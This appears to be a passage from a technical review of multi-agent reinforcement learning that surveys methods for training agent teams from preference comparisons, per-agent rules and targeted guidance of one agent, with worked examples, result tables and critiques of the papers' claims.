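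The program divides the value using a weighted version of VDN's sum for both $Q_{\text{tot}}$ and $V_{\text{tot}}$. A network sets the non-negative weights from what the whole team observes. Bui and colleagues chose a plain weighted sum because more flexible combinations had overfitted small datasets in earlier work. They also prove that, with such a sum, a local optimum of the training objective for the agents' values is also a global one.

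Each agent then learns by imitating the recorded actions, weighted by $e^{(Q_{\text{tot}} - V_{\text{tot}})/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1$, a joint action one point better than the value of its state gets a weight of 2.7, and one a point worse gets 0.37. All the agents get the same weight at a given step, so if the joint action was good overall, robot 3 imitates its own blocking as strongly as robots 1 and 2 imitate their good moves. Robot 3 learns to prefer its better action only over many steps, when that action has appeared with different actions by the other robots.

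Bui and colleagues note that no human-labelled preference datasets exist for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so they made two kinds of label without human judges. The first ranks episodes by the quality of the dataset they came from, so an episode from a good team ranks above one from a poor team. For the second, the language model GPT-4o compared written descriptions of the two episodes, with details such as each unit's remaining health. The researchers used 2,000 pairs of episodes for each StarCraft task. The table shows win rates in percent for four battles; all but the last column use the quality labels.

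| Battle | Each agent learns alone | Unweighted sum | Reward model first | O-MAPL | O-MAPL, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 60.4 | 71.1 | 63.5 | 74.4 | 79.5 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 14.3 | 16.8 | 16.0 | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| corridor | 89.8 | 93.9 | 49.0 | 93.2 | 94.5 |

At least half of the improvement over separate learning comes from adding the agents' values together. The learned weights contribute less. The 3-point gap between the unweighted sum and O-MAPL in the first battle is weak evidence that the weights help, because the reported spread is wide (74.4 ± 24.7). Training a reward model first did much worse in the corridor battle.

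The GPT-4o labels gave higher win rates than the quality labels in most battles. A likely reason is that a poor team sometimes plays a good episode. That episode is still labelled bad under the quality labels, while GPT-4o had a description of what happened in it. But both kinds of label were meant to pick out good play at StarCraft, which is also what the win rate measures.

### Asking about each agent

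A more direct solution is to ask the judge about individual agents. For every pair of segments, Kou and colleagues collect one answer about the team and one about each agent, saying in which segment that agent did better. A team of five therefore needs six answers per pair. They describe an earlier method, DPM, that ranks the agents against each other at every time step. With five agents and segments of 20 steps, DPM needs 400 comparisons per pair of segments, and its developers used GPT-4o to supply them.

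From these answers, the program learns a score $\rho_i$ for how well agent $i$ did in a segment. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\omega_i = \frac{e^{\rho_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour the highest-scoring agents. With $\tau = 1$ and the scores 2, 2 and −1 from episode A, the three robots get weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Training then moves each robot's policy towards its own actions in the preferred episode, in proportion to its weight, so robot 3 hardly learns from its blocking.

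Training moves the policies away from the actions recorded in the losing episode. If the scores were used unchanged, robot 3 would have the largest weight in episode B, and training would push it away from its good behaviour. The program therefore reverses the signs of the scores for the losing episode. The weights for B become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so most of the push falls on robots 1 and 2. Robot 3 will learn to repeat its good behaviour only if that behaviour appears in an episode that wins another comparison.

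A script acted as the judge in the experiments. It used the true reward to judge the teams. Kou and colleagues had built the teams by mixing policies of different quality, so the script could judge each agent by which policy had controlled it, favouring the better one. They labelled 500 pairs for each of two datasets per battle and used the program to label 3,000 more.

In 19 of 24 cases (12 StarCraft battles with two datasets each), the method achieved a higher average return than a standard offline algorithm with access to the true reward, though some of the margins were tiny. The comparisons may have been more useful than the true reward because they included information about which agents had the better policies, which the team reward lacks. A person watching a crowded battle would have to work out which agents were better, and would sometimes get it wrong.

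Kou and colleagues also tested the reversed weights. On the weaker dataset for one battle, the return was 9.46 with the reversal and 6.82 without it, and the other three comparisons also favoured the reversal. However, the four returns without the reversal also appear, with two of them swapped, as the results for a different variant in another comparison. At least one of the two sets is probably a copying error, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

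### A separate judge for each agent

In some teams, the agents have such different jobs that one judge can't assess them all. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own judge, who compares segments based only on that agent's contribution. The program fits one reward model per agent and adds their outputs to get a team reward. It then trains the team with QMIX, collecting new comparisons at regular intervals.

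They prove that a team that maximises this sum has reached a Nash equilibrium for the true reward if the reward models match the judges perfectly and several other assumptions hold. One assumption is that a judge prefers an agent's new behaviour exactly when it raises the team's true return, so judges can't express preferences about anything beyond that return. For example, if the true return is the game score and both solutions score 10, a judge who prefers the one with robot 1 at the left landmark violates the assumption. The proof applies to an additional outcome only if the true return includes it and every judge values it in the same way.

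Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on three particle-navigation tasks. In one of them, a speaker that can't move has to tell a listener which landmark to visit. The judges were hand-written rules. In that task, the speaker's rule scored how well its messages matched the target landmark, and the listener's rule scored how accurately it navigated to the landmark named in the message. The final returns were close to those of QMIX with the true reward, though slightly lower in Simple Spread. The results were similar on a simulated phone production line, where three agents set the speed of assembly stages to finish many phones without overfilling the buffers or wasting energy.

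These experiments show that comparisons can carry enough information to train a team. Each rule is a formula for one agent's contribution, and the program was given the rule's choices instead of its scores. The experiments therefore don't test the case that motivates the method, where nobody can write the formula.

MAGPIE also beat two methods that use only verdicts on the whole team, but this comparison depends heavily on how Mu and colleagues produced those verdicts. They chose a verdict at random whenever the agents' individual preferences disagreed, to imitate an overloaded human judge. Three agents with independent preferences, each equally likely to favour either segment, would disagree in three quarters of pairs. The preferences are probably correlated, which would make the actual share lower. Even so, a real judge may well have a useful opinion about an episode in which one agent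 did badly and two did well.

### Which behaviour the recordings must contain

An offline method can't try out anything missing from its recordings, so recording only one good team leaves out information the method needs. Suppose that in every recording, robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right. The table gives two possible versions of what the judge values.

| Joint action | Version 1 | Version 2 |
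|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 left, robot 2 right (recorded) | 10 | 10 |
| Both left | 0 | 20 |
| Both right | 0 | 0 |
| Robot 1 right, robot 2 left | 10 | 0 |

The recordings look the same in both versions. The recorded behaviour is an equilibrium in version 1 but not in version 2, where robot 2 could raise the value from 10 to 20 by going left. The only equilibrium in version 2 is for both robots to go left, which is worth nothing in version 1. So no method that uses only these recordings can give an answer that is an equilibrium in both versions, however many recordings there are. Comparisons don't help either, because every episode is the same.

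*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies two conditions on the data. The data contain one answer per agent for each pair of episodes, a format taken from 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues on multi-agent learning from human feedback. One condition, *unilateral coverage*, requires recordings of an equilibrium and of what happens when any single agent departs from it. In the example, the recordings would also have to include "both left" and "both right", which is enough to tell the two versions apart. The last row of the table can be missing, because both robots would have to change at once to get there.

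*Uniform coverage* requires much more. If five agents each choose once from ten actions, there are 100,000 joint actions, but only 46 are either a given equilibrium or one agent's departure from it. Nika and colleagues weaken the requirement by assuming that rewards are a weighted sum of known features of the state and joint action, so the data need to cover every direction in the feature space instead of every joint action. The differences in features between compared episodes must also vary in every direction, because the judge's answers only reveal differences between episodes.

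Unilateral coverage is enough to confirm an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be a poor one. In the example of the two companies that share a warehouse, recordings of both working for speed and of each switching alone satisfy the condition, but they never show the better equilibrium, where both save space. If people want an outcome that requires two agents to change together, the recordings must also show them doing so.

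### Corrupted judgements

The Bradley-Terry model allows for a judge who sometimes picks the worse of two similar episodes, but not for answers unrelated to the episodes, whether from a careless annotator or someone who wants to sabotage the team. Nika and colleagues consider the worst case, in which an attacker sees the whole dataset and changes a fraction $\epsilon$ of it at will, including the recordings.

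Their method for uniform coverage first estimates each agent's reward with a form of logistic regression that resists corrupted examples. Since the estimate can still be wrong, the method keeps a range of plausible rewards around it. For each joint policy, it then estimates the *Nash gap*, the total the agents could gain if each switched policy while the others kept theirs. It uses the highest plausible rewards to value switching and the lowest to value staying, then picks the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap.

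The guaranteed limit on the Nash gap depends on the coverage. Under uniform coverage, it includes a term that grows almost in proportion to the corrupted share, $\epsilon$. Under unilateral coverage, Nika and colleagues use a different method, and the term grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If the corrupted share falls from 4% to 1%, the term shrinks to roughly a quarter under uniform coverage, but only to half under unilateral coverage. More comparisons reduce a separate error term but not this one, so a larger dataset with the same share of bad answers doesn't remove the damage. Both terms also grow with the number of agents.

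These two methods need too much computation to be practical. A third needs far less and has the same $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ term, but it aims for a weaker solution called a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the agents draw their joint action from a shared random plan, and no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. To follow the plan, the agents need a common signal when they act, which not every team has.

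All three guarantees are mathematical and assume that honest answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Whether people's answers about teams follow that model is an empirical question.

### Rules about how each agent should act

If people can give rules for how an agent should act in certain situations, they can skip comparisons. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents LIGHT, a method that turns such rules into a separate reward for each agent. One of its StarCraft rules is that an agent with health below 15, or with no attack available, should most likely move. Because the rules are imprecise and cover only some situations, they give probabilities instead of fixed commands.

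At every step, a network transforms the rule's preferences over actions and the agent's own, and the program gives the agent an intrinsic reward equal to minus the Euclidean distance between the results. To illustrate without the transformation, suppose the rule's preferences are 0.8 for moving, 0.1 for attacking and 0.1 for waiting, while the agent's are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The agent's intrinsic reward is $-\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = -0.71$. If its preferences shift to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the reward rises to −0.14.

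The program averages the agents' intrinsic rewards and adds a weighted version of that average to the extrinsic reward. Each agent also learns from its own intrinsic reward, so no judgement of the whole team has to be divided among the agents. But a bad rule can change which policy is best, because this is not potential-based shaping.

Wu and colleagues used decision trees to extract rules from recorded play, then selected a few that fitted human knowledge. They call the rules themselves human knowledge, although people chose them from a program's output, and nobody judged the trained team.

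In four StarCraft battles where the only rewards were for winning and for units' deaths, LIGHT outperformed all five comparison methods. With the usual, more frequent rewards, most methods won nearly every time. Replacing the rules with random preferences lowered the win rate in the two battles where Wu and colleagues tried it, so the content of the rules mattered.

They also measured how often the agents acted as the rules recommend, over 100 test episodes. In one battle, the share was 85% with LIGHT and 71% with QMIX, and in another it was 90% and 82%. This measure is more relevant to outcomes beyond winning than the win rate alone, because it tracks the behaviour the designers asked for. But QMIX followed the rules most of the time without ever receiving them, so the rules largely describe good play. The experiment therefore shows that the agents picked up the guidance, but not what would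 happen to the win rate if people wanted something that good play doesn't already involve.

### Judgements about something other than the score

*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) is the most extreme case of judging episodes by score alone. The environment gives a reward only at the end of an episode, and the program compares episodes by preferring the one with the higher reward. A language model can make the comparisons instead if the episodes are easy to describe. The aim is to work out which steps led to a good result, and the score is a sensible basis for comparison for that purpose.

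Having a script label pairs of episodes by their scores is a poor test of whether a method can learn what people want beyond the score. The operator of the robot with the weak battery wants robot 1 at the left landmark, but both solutions score 10. The script gives a tie to whichever episode comes first in the pair, so the label is arbitrary in the comparison that matters to the operator. Scripts that can declare a tie avoid this, but a tie still doesn't train the team to choose the solution the operator wants.

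A scripted judge could still provide a better test with little effort. It would choose the higher-scoring of two episodes or, if the scores were equal, the one with robot 1 on the left. Researchers would then measure the trained team's game score and how often it sends robot 1 left. They could repeat the test with a judge that accepts a score 1 point lower, then 5 points lower, to get robot 1 on the left, and see whether the team makes the same trade.

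Researchers still have to ask people to find out whether they can give useful answers, though, and the number of labels in these experiments indicates how much work that would be. At 20 seconds per comparison, one person would need about 11 hours to label 2,000 pairs for one StarCraft battle. The 500 pairs of Kou and colleagues need 3,000 answers for a team of five, or nearly 17 hours at the same speed. MAGPIE repeatedly updates its reward models during training, and each update needs 300 comparisons per agent, or 5 hours of judging for a team of three. Pairs with equal game scores would be good ones to label, because the score doesn't indicate which episode the person would choose.

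## Guiding one agent instead of the whole team

Once a designer has a reward for the desired outcome, whether written by hand or learned from judgements, they have to decide which agents should receive it. Guiding every agent isn't always possible. Liu and colleagues give the example of cars merging onto a highway without a common communication protocol. Nobody can instruct all the cars at once, but someone may be able to tell one to slow down at the right moment, and the cars around it can then adjust.

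They compare three arrangements. In *direct interaction*, the agents get no guidance and must learn to coordinate from the game score and their own observations. In *global intervention*, a coordinator guides every agent. In *targeted intervention*, the designer guides one agent and relies on its influence over the others. For example, the designer might reward robot 1 for going to the left landmark. Robot 2 gets no instructions, but it learns to go right because that is how the team scores.

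Targeted intervention does not improve coordination until the other agents adjust. Suppose three agents each pick one of three landmarks at random. The probability that they cover all three is 6/27, or 22%. If one agent always goes to landmark A while the others still pick at random, the probability is still 22% (2/9). It rises to 50% once the others learn to avoid A and pick at random between the remaining two.

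### Influence diagrams and relevance graphs

To analyse when guiding one agent should help, Liu and colleagues use *multi-agent influence diagrams*, which they take from work by Koller and Milch (2003). A diagram has three kinds of node:

- a chance node is a quantity that no agent controls, such as the order of the cards in a deck;
- a decision node is a choice that one agent makes;
- a utility node is a payoff to one agent.

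An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the quantity at the arrow's other end when it chooses. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends on that quantity. In the landmark game, each robot's decision has an arrow to every robot's payoff. No arrow connects the decisions, because the robots move at the same time.

The diagram makes it possible to check whether the best choice at one decision, $D$, depends on the rule an agent uses at another, $D'$. The test has three steps:

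1. Add an imaginary node with an arrow into $D'$. It stands for an unknown change in the rule used there.
2. Treat $D$, and everything the agent knows when it makes that decision, as known.
3. Look for an open path from the imaginary node to a payoff of that agent that $D$ can affect.

A path can follow arrows in either direction, but a known quantity blocks any path through it. The exception is a node where two arrows on the path meet head to head, which blocks the path unless the agent knows its value or the value of something that depends on it. If any path is unblocked, $D'$ is *s-reachable* from $D$. The *relevance graph* shows only the decisions, with an arrow from $D'$ to $D$ whenever $D'$ is s-reachable from $D$.

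In the landmark game, a path runs from the imaginary node through robot 2's decision to robot 1's payoff. Robot 1 doesn't know robot 2's decision, so the path is open, and robot 1's best choice depends on robot 2's rule. The same holds with the robots swapped, so the relevance graph has an arrow in each direction, which makes a cycle.

If robot 2 moves second and sees where robot 1 went, robot 1's best choice still depends on how robot 2 will respond. But robot 2 knows robot 1's move, which blocks every path from robot 1's rule to robot 2's payoff, so the graph has one arrow and no cycle.

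In Hanabi, seeing the other player's move is not enough because the players have different information. For example, player 1 sees a card in player 2's hand and gives a hint, and player 2 then decides whether to play the card. The hint has arrows coming in from the card and from the imaginary node for player 1's rule. Player 2 knows the hint but not the card, so the path from player 1's rule through the hint to the card, and on to the score, is open. Player 2 therefore has to know how player 1 chooses hints, and player 1 has to know how player 2 will read them. This cycle formalizes the fact that a convention is useful only if teammates share it.

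Without a cycle, we can solve the decisions in order, starting with one that depends on no other. In the game where robot 2 moves second, we first find robot 2's best reply to each of robot 1's moves, and then robot 1's best move. A cycle has no such starting point, and for independent learners this difficulty appears as nonstationarity. Centralised training handles a cycle by choosing the rules for all its decisions together.

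Koller and Milch showed that solving the decisions or blocks in order leads to a Nash equilibrium if the whole model is known. Liu and colleagues extend this to learning agents by analogy. A cycle removes a guarantee, but independent learners can still do well when there is a cycle.

### The pre-strategy intervention

Liu and colleagues guide the targeted agent with a *pre-strategy intervention*. They adapted the idea from Hammond and colleagues (2023), who used it to ask what would happen in a game if some players committed to a policy before the others chose. The intervention adds a new decision node, $D_{pre}$, with an arrow into the targeted agent's decision $D$. A *pre-policy* sets its value:

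$$\delta_{pre}: \text{dom}(Pa(D)) \times \mathcal{Z} \to \Delta(\text{dom}(\sigma_{pre}))$$

The inputs are what the agent knows when it decides, $Pa(D)$, and a signal from $\mathcal{Z}$ that represents the desired outcome. The output is a probability distribution over pre-strategies $\sigma_{pre}$, the guidance the agent receives.

The goal is a composite utility that adds the secondary goal, meaning the desired outcome, to the task:

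$$U_{tot} = U_{task} + U_{sec}$$

The targeted agent maximises this sum, while the other agents maximise $U_{task}$ alone. Let $u^*$ be the best value of the sum. Training can end in any of several equilibria $\hat\sigma$, and the intervention changes how likely each one is. Its *causal effect* is the change in the probability of reaching $u^*$:

$$\Delta_{CE} = \sum_{\hat\sigma} P(U_{tot}=u^* \mid \hat\sigma)\,P(\hat\sigma \mid do(\sigma_{pre})) \;-\; \sum_{\hat\sigma} P(U_{tot}=u^* \mid \hat\sigma)\,P(\hat\sigma)$$

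The $do$ means that the designer imposes $\sigma_{pre}$ from outside. Suppose robot 1 gets a bonus of 1 at the left landmark, so the best total is 11. If unguided training ends with robot 1 on the left in 50% of runs and guided training does so in 90%, the causal effect is 0.4.

In the experiments, Liu and colleagues train on the expected sum of the task and intrinsic rewards, which can favour a different policy than the causal effect does. Suppose the best possible total is 25. One joint policy gets 25 in half its games and 0 in the rest, while another always gets 20. The first is better by the causal effect because the second never reaches 25, but the second has the higher average, 20 against 12.5.

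### The logistics game, worked through

Liu and colleagues illustrate the intervention with the two companies that share a warehouse. Each cell gives company A's payoff and then company B's.

| | B saves space | B works for speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A saves space** | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| **A works for speed** | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

Suppose the designer pays A a bonus $b$ for saving space. If B works for speed, A gets $3+b$ by saving space and 5 otherwise. If B saves space, A gets $9+b$ by saving space and 6 otherwise. Any bonus above 2 therefore makes saving space a *dominant* choice for A, meaning it is better whatever B does.

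B gets no bonus. If A saves space with probability $p$, B can expect:

$$\text{saving space: } 9p + 3(1-p) = 3+6p \qquad\quad \text{speed: } 6p + 5(1-p) = 5+p$$

Saving space is better for B once $p$ is above 0.4, so B will switch before A has switched completely. A smaller bonus can also work if B is still experimenting. If B saves space with probability $q$, A prefers to save space too when $q > (2-b)/5$. A bonus of $b = 1$ is therefore enough if B saves space in a quarter of its rounds.

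The designer can remove the bonus once B saves space often enough. If B saves space only 30% of the time when the bonus ends, A can expect 4.8 from saving space and 5.3 from speed, so it goes back to speed. At 50%, A can expect 6 from saving space and 5.5 from speed, so it keeps saving space. Once both companies have switched, neither needs a bonus, because either one would drop from 9 to 6 if it went back to speed.

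These thresholds come from the payoffs. Liu and colleagues describe a signal that makes saving space look better to A but don't specify the signal's size, and they assume B will choose its best response. If the companies were a true team, each receiving the sum of the two payoffs, guidance would be easier. A would lose 1 instead of 2 by changing alone, and B would follow once $p$ was above 0.1.

Guiding one agent towards an outcome that lowers the score is harder, because the unguided agents then have a reason to resist. For example, the operator with one camera wants both robots at the same landmark, even though this scores 0 instead of 10. If only robot 1 gets a bonus of 12 when the robots are together, it prefers to join robot 2, while robot 2 still prefers to be somewhere else. In the only equilibrium, each robot chooses between the landmarks with equal probability, so they are together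 half the time and the average score is 5. If both robots received the bonus, neither would want to leave once they were together. Liu and colleagues assume that such conflicts don't occur, which matters more for targeted guidance than for guidance to everyone.

### What the theory establishes

Liu and colleagues write that their intervention can provably reach the composite outcome, but they prove only that some intervention doesn't lower the probability of the best total and that some intervention has the largest causal effect. Their proof of the first part uses an empty intervention, which changes nothing. The second part follows from a standard theorem about when a function has a maximum, and the largest effect could be zero. For example, if the targeted robot works in a separate room and the operator wants something from the robots elsewhere, no guidance to the targeted robot will help.

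The theorem also needs an assumption called upper semicontinuity. As the guidance approaches some setting, the probability of success must not approach a value higher than the one at that setting. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If one player plays rock slightly less than a third of the time, the opponent's best share of paper jumps from a third to 0. The assumption allows this jump, but not the jump from a third to 1 that occurs if the player plays rock slightly more than a third of the time. One fix is to assume that an agent with several equally good replies picks the one the designer prefers. Without such an assumption, guidance might get arbitrarily close to the best probability without reaching it, so the problem matters little in practice.

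The claim that guidance removes the cycle from the relevance graph matters more, because Liu and colleagues use it to explain why guided independent learners improve. They draw graphs without cycles for both global and targeted intervention. But they also define the targeted agent's utility as the shared task reward plus the secondary reward, and with that definition, applying the test to the landmark game still gives a cycle. The path from the imaginary node runs through robot 2's decision to the game score, which is still part of robot 1's utility. The guidance gives robot 1 information about the desired outcome but not about robot 2's move, so it doesn't block this path. The path in the other direction is also open.

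The arrow from robot 2's decision to robot 1's would disappear if robot 1's utility contained only the bonus and the bonus depended only on robot 1's own move. Liu and colleagues state that their implementation keeps the learning problem solvable and provide diagrams for it, but they don't explain how the arrow disappears when the utility also includes the shared task. Their diagrams for team games draw arrows from the individual utilities to a separate team reward node, although their definition of an influence diagram doesn't allow arrows out of a utility node.

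Guidance can still have its intended effect. With a bonus of 3 in the logistics game, A's best choice no longer depends on B. The relevance graph still has both arrows because it shows only which payoffs depend on which decisions, not the size of the bonus. A designer could also fix the targeted agent's policy, which would turn its decision into a chance node. That would remove the cycle in a team of two, but in a team of three, the two unguided agents would still depend on each other.

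For future work, Liu and colleagues suggest a training method that would follow their analysis more closely. The targeted agent would update its policy alone, and the other agents would then update theirs together with centralised training.

### The pre-policy as a network

In the implementation, each observation goes to three networks at once: the base algorithm's usual network, a graph network, and the *pre-policy module*, which also receives the intrinsic reward from the previous step. The program joins the three outputs and uses them to compute the agent's action values, or passes them to the critic if the base algorithm has one. All the parts train together on the task reward plus the intrinsic reward.

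When the module feeds the action values, the agent needs it to act, so the program must keep computing the intrinsic reward after training. This is easy when the reward is based on the distance to a landmark. If the reward is learned from human judgements, the reward model would have to run for as long as the team is in use. With IPPO and MAPPO, the module feeds the critic, so the trained agent can act without it. But then the guidance is no longer an input to the agent's decision, although the definition of the intervention requires it to be.

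The graph network treats parts of one agent's observation, such as agents and landmarks, as nodes and passes information between linked nodes. The designer can set the links by hand, or the network can learn them. This network is separate from the relevance graph, which is used to check which decisions depend on each other.

Many cooperative systems use *parameter sharing*, in which all agents run the same network and train it on everyone's experience. Liu and colleagues give each agent its own network instead, because guiding one agent through a shared network would change the others too. The drawback is that each network in a team of three learns from only a third of the experience.

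Their "intrinsic reward ratio" is 0.6 for the fixed landmark with IQL and VDN, 0.2 for the landmark farthest from the teammates, and between 0.02 and 0.035 in Hanabi. If the ratio multiplies the intrinsic reward, as its name suggests, a Hanabi agent would have to give roughly 30 to 50 penalised hints to lose the equivalent of one point. That penalty is too small to make a convention dominant in the way that a bonus of 3 makes saving space dominant. It probably works by influencing the choice between strategies that score about equally well.

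### What the experiments compared

Liu and colleagues tested the method in Simple Spread with three agents and in two-player Hanabi. Each team trained for 2 million steps in Simple Spread (about five minutes) and a billion steps in Hanabi (about an hour). They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and plotted the average extrinsic and intrinsic returns with 95% confidence intervals. The base algorithms were IQL, VDN and QMIX in Simple Spread, and IPPO, MAPPO, PQN-IQL and PQN-VDN in Hanabi. The last two are versions of IQL and VDN built on PQN, a simplified form of deep Q-learning.

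In the main Simple Spread test, guided IQL's game score was about the same as VDN's and clearly higher than unguided IQL's. In Hanabi with the "5 Save" reward, guided independent learners did as well as centralised methods or better. Liu and colleagues take both results as support for their analysis of relevance graphs. A simpler explanation is that when one agent settles early on a landmark, the environment becomes more stable for its teammates. Liu and colleagues similarly credit the guided agent's predictable movements for the higher score in the fixed-landmark test.

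One of their control experiments also counts against the explanation from relevance graphs. They trained teams in which one agent received the same intrinsic reward but had no pre-policy module. These teams achieved the desired outcome about as well as teams with the module, but had notably lower game scores. The module gives the agent another input, and by the s-reachability test, this leaves both arrows of the cycle in place. The relevance graph is the same with and without the module, so it can't explain the difference in score.

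Liu and colleagues conclude that the module helps the agent pursue the outcome without neglecting the task. The module receives the latest intrinsic reward, which may help by making the total reward easier to predict. But the module also makes the network larger, which could explain the benefit instead. A control with an equally large module that received only the observation would help separate these explanations.

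### One guided agent against two

Liu and colleagues also trained teams in which every agent had the module and the intrinsic reward. In two-player Hanabi, game scores were similar to those of teams with one guided agent, but the average intrinsic return per guided agent was often lower. The researchers suggest that agents with the same guidance may duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

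Their measure favours the team with one guided agent. Suppose two players together break the "5 Save" rule ten times in a game by giving urgent hints while a teammate's 5 has no hint. If only player 1 is guided, player 2 can give eight of those hints without a penalty, leaving the guided agent with a return of −2. If both are guided and give five each, their average return is −5, even though the team broke the rule just as often.

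They also tested four-player teams using PQN-VDN. The team with one guided agent scored significantly higher than both the unguided team and the fully guided team. This is better evidence for guiding one agent, because it concerns the game score and does not depend on which agents are penalized. They also trained a four-player team with the intrinsic reward but no module, but the difference they describe in the text covers only the other two teams.

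### LIIR and LAIES

Two of the comparison methods give every agent its own intrinsic reward but are designed only to raise the game score. LIIR (Du and colleagues, 2019) learns each agent's reward. LAIES, from *Lazy Agents* (2023), rewards agents for the causal effect of their actions on the world around them. Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved higher game scores than both in Simple Spread and Hanabi.

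LAIES was tested with only one of its two components, the one that measures each agent's own effect. The omitted component measures the effect of the agents' joint effort. The stated reason for omitting it was that it needs the agents' joint actions in training, which the proposed method and the other baselines do not use. This reason fits IQL better than VDN, which trains on the sum of the values of the actions that all the agents took. The result therefore doesn't show how the full LAIES method would have done.

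The methods also had different information. The guided Hanabi agent received a reward based on a convention that human players had worked out, while LIIR and LAIES had to find useful behaviour without it. The comparison shows that giving human knowledge to one agent can help more than giving general incentives to all agents. A comparison would have to give every method the same knowledge to show that one is the right number of agents to guide.

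### Shared networks, noise and equilibria

The method generally beat unguided teams with separate networks by a wide margin on both returns. This also held for the second landmark reward and for "The Chop", except that the difference was smaller with IPPO. The method often did only about as well as unguided teams with a shared network. Simple Spread and Hanabi suit a shared network well because the agents have the same abilities and similar jobs. A designer who wants only a higher score in these games could therefore share the network and do without guidance. The case for the method is stronger when the designer wants the desired outcome itself, or when the agents can't share a network, for example because different companies built them.

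Liu and colleagues also added noise to the agents' beliefs about which cards they held, using PQN-VDN and "The Chop".

| When the noise was present | Size of noise | Game score | Following the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | 0.2 | Generally higher than unguided teams | Still effective |
| Training only | 0.05 | Higher than unguided teams | Similar to unguided teams with separate networks |
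| Testing only | 0.02 | Similar to unguided teams with a shared network | No significant advantage over unguided teams with separate networks |

The guided agents kept to the convention under the strongest noise, as long as the noise was the same in training and testing. When conditions changed between training and testing, they largely lost this advantage, even under much weaker noise. A change in conditions may therefore do more harm than the noise itself, although this result comes from only one algorithm and one convention. Such changes are a concern for any convention that people want to rely on after training.

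Liu and colleagues interpret the high intrinsic return in Hanabi as convergence to the preferred Nash equilibrium, and the baselines' low return as a sign that they were probably stuck in worse ones. The returns alone can't establish that a team is at an equilibrium. To check, researchers could freeze one player, train the other again from scratch and see whether it finds a better response. One would also expect a low intrinsic return from a team that had settled on a different, equally good convention.

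### Which agent to guide, and how many

In all the main experiments, Liu and colleagues chose the targeted agent by hand. They argue that this keeps the comparison controlled and that a human operator might choose in the same way. The choice probably matters little when the agents are identical, but it could matter a lot when their abilities or positions differ.

In one experiment, which used IQL in a version of Simple Spread, one agent moved five times as fast as the other two. Teams did slightly better when guidance went to one of the slower agents rather than the fast one. Liu and colleagues think the main difficulty was coordination between the two slower agents, so making one of them more predictable helped.

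They suggest that empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can affect its surroundings, might help designers choose which agent to guide. *MAGIC*, by Yu, Cong and colleagues, measures the long-term causal influence that agents have on one another and turns it into intrinsic rewards. A designer could also use such a measure to rank candidates for guidance. In a small team, it may be simplest to guide each agent in turn and compare the results.

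The analysis with influence diagrams assumes that the designer knows which agents and events affect each other. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation because it is hard to know in realistic settings, and they propose learning the structure from data. If a diagram of the warehouse leaves out a narrow aisle that two robots both use, the designer could conclude that neither robot has much influence on the other.

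Guiding one agent may also be too little. Suppose eleven companies play the logistics game in randomly chosen pairs. An unguided company will save space only if more than 40% of its ten possible partners do, which means at least five of them. A single guided company is only 10% of those partners, and a larger bonus wouldn't change that.

Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) prove a similar result for large populations in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*. Their agents meet in random pairs and choose between a safe action and a risky one that gives a higher payoff if both choose it. The designer makes some of the agents more willing to take risks. If those agents make up less than a minimum share of the population, then no matter how willing they are to take risks, the better outcome will not be the stable one in the long run.

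Guiding too few agents can do harm. In one of their examples, everyone gets 4 if all choose the risky action and 2 if all choose the safe one. When 30% of the agents like risk and the rest avoid it, the two groups settle on different actions and the average payoff is 1.97, slightly less than if everyone had played safe. The agents in this model switch actions by a simple rule instead of training policies, so the exact thresholds won't apply to reinforcement learners. But the largest team that Liu and colleagues tested had only four agents. In a large population, a designer would probably have to guide several agents at once, which they leave for future work.

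## Training agents to help a human teammate reach their own goals

The operator in the warehouse examples is outside the team and decides what the robots should do. A person who works on the team may also have goals that the team's score leaves out. In an online game, for instance, people want to win and to make some good moves themselves, but four very strong computer teammates can win a match while leaving the fifth player little to do. A *helper agent* pursues its human teammate's goals as well as the team's task.

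In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained helper agents for Honor of Kings, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy the crystal in each other's base. They first asked 30 experienced players to vote for up to five goals. A high MVP ("most valuable player") score got the most votes, ahead of winning the match. The other popular goals were taking part in team fights, getting more highlights (double kills or better) and collecting more resources.

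A *human reward* encodes these four goals. The player gets 1 point for each kill or assist, loses 1 for each death and gets 2 for a highlight, with further points for things like health and resources. Kills, assists and deaths have the same weights in the agents' own training reward. The player's goals therefore overlap substantially with playing well, and the conflict is probably mostly over who gets the kill or the resource.

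### Counting only the improvement

The direct approach is to train the agents on $G + \alpha G^H$, where $G$ is the return from the task, $G^H$ is the player's return from the human reward, and $\alpha$ is a weight. To see the problem, suppose the player will earn 6 points in the next part of the match if the agents play as usual. If a nearby agent ignores the player, the player earns those 6 points. If the agent escorts them into a fight, they earn 8, and if it takes a monster they were about to kill, they earn 5.

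If the agent's reward is the player's whole return, it gets 6 for ignoring the player, who would have earned those points anyway, and 5 for costing them a point. Subtracting 6 from each return leaves only what the agent contributed, which is 0 for ignoring the player, 2 for helping them and −1 for costing them a point.

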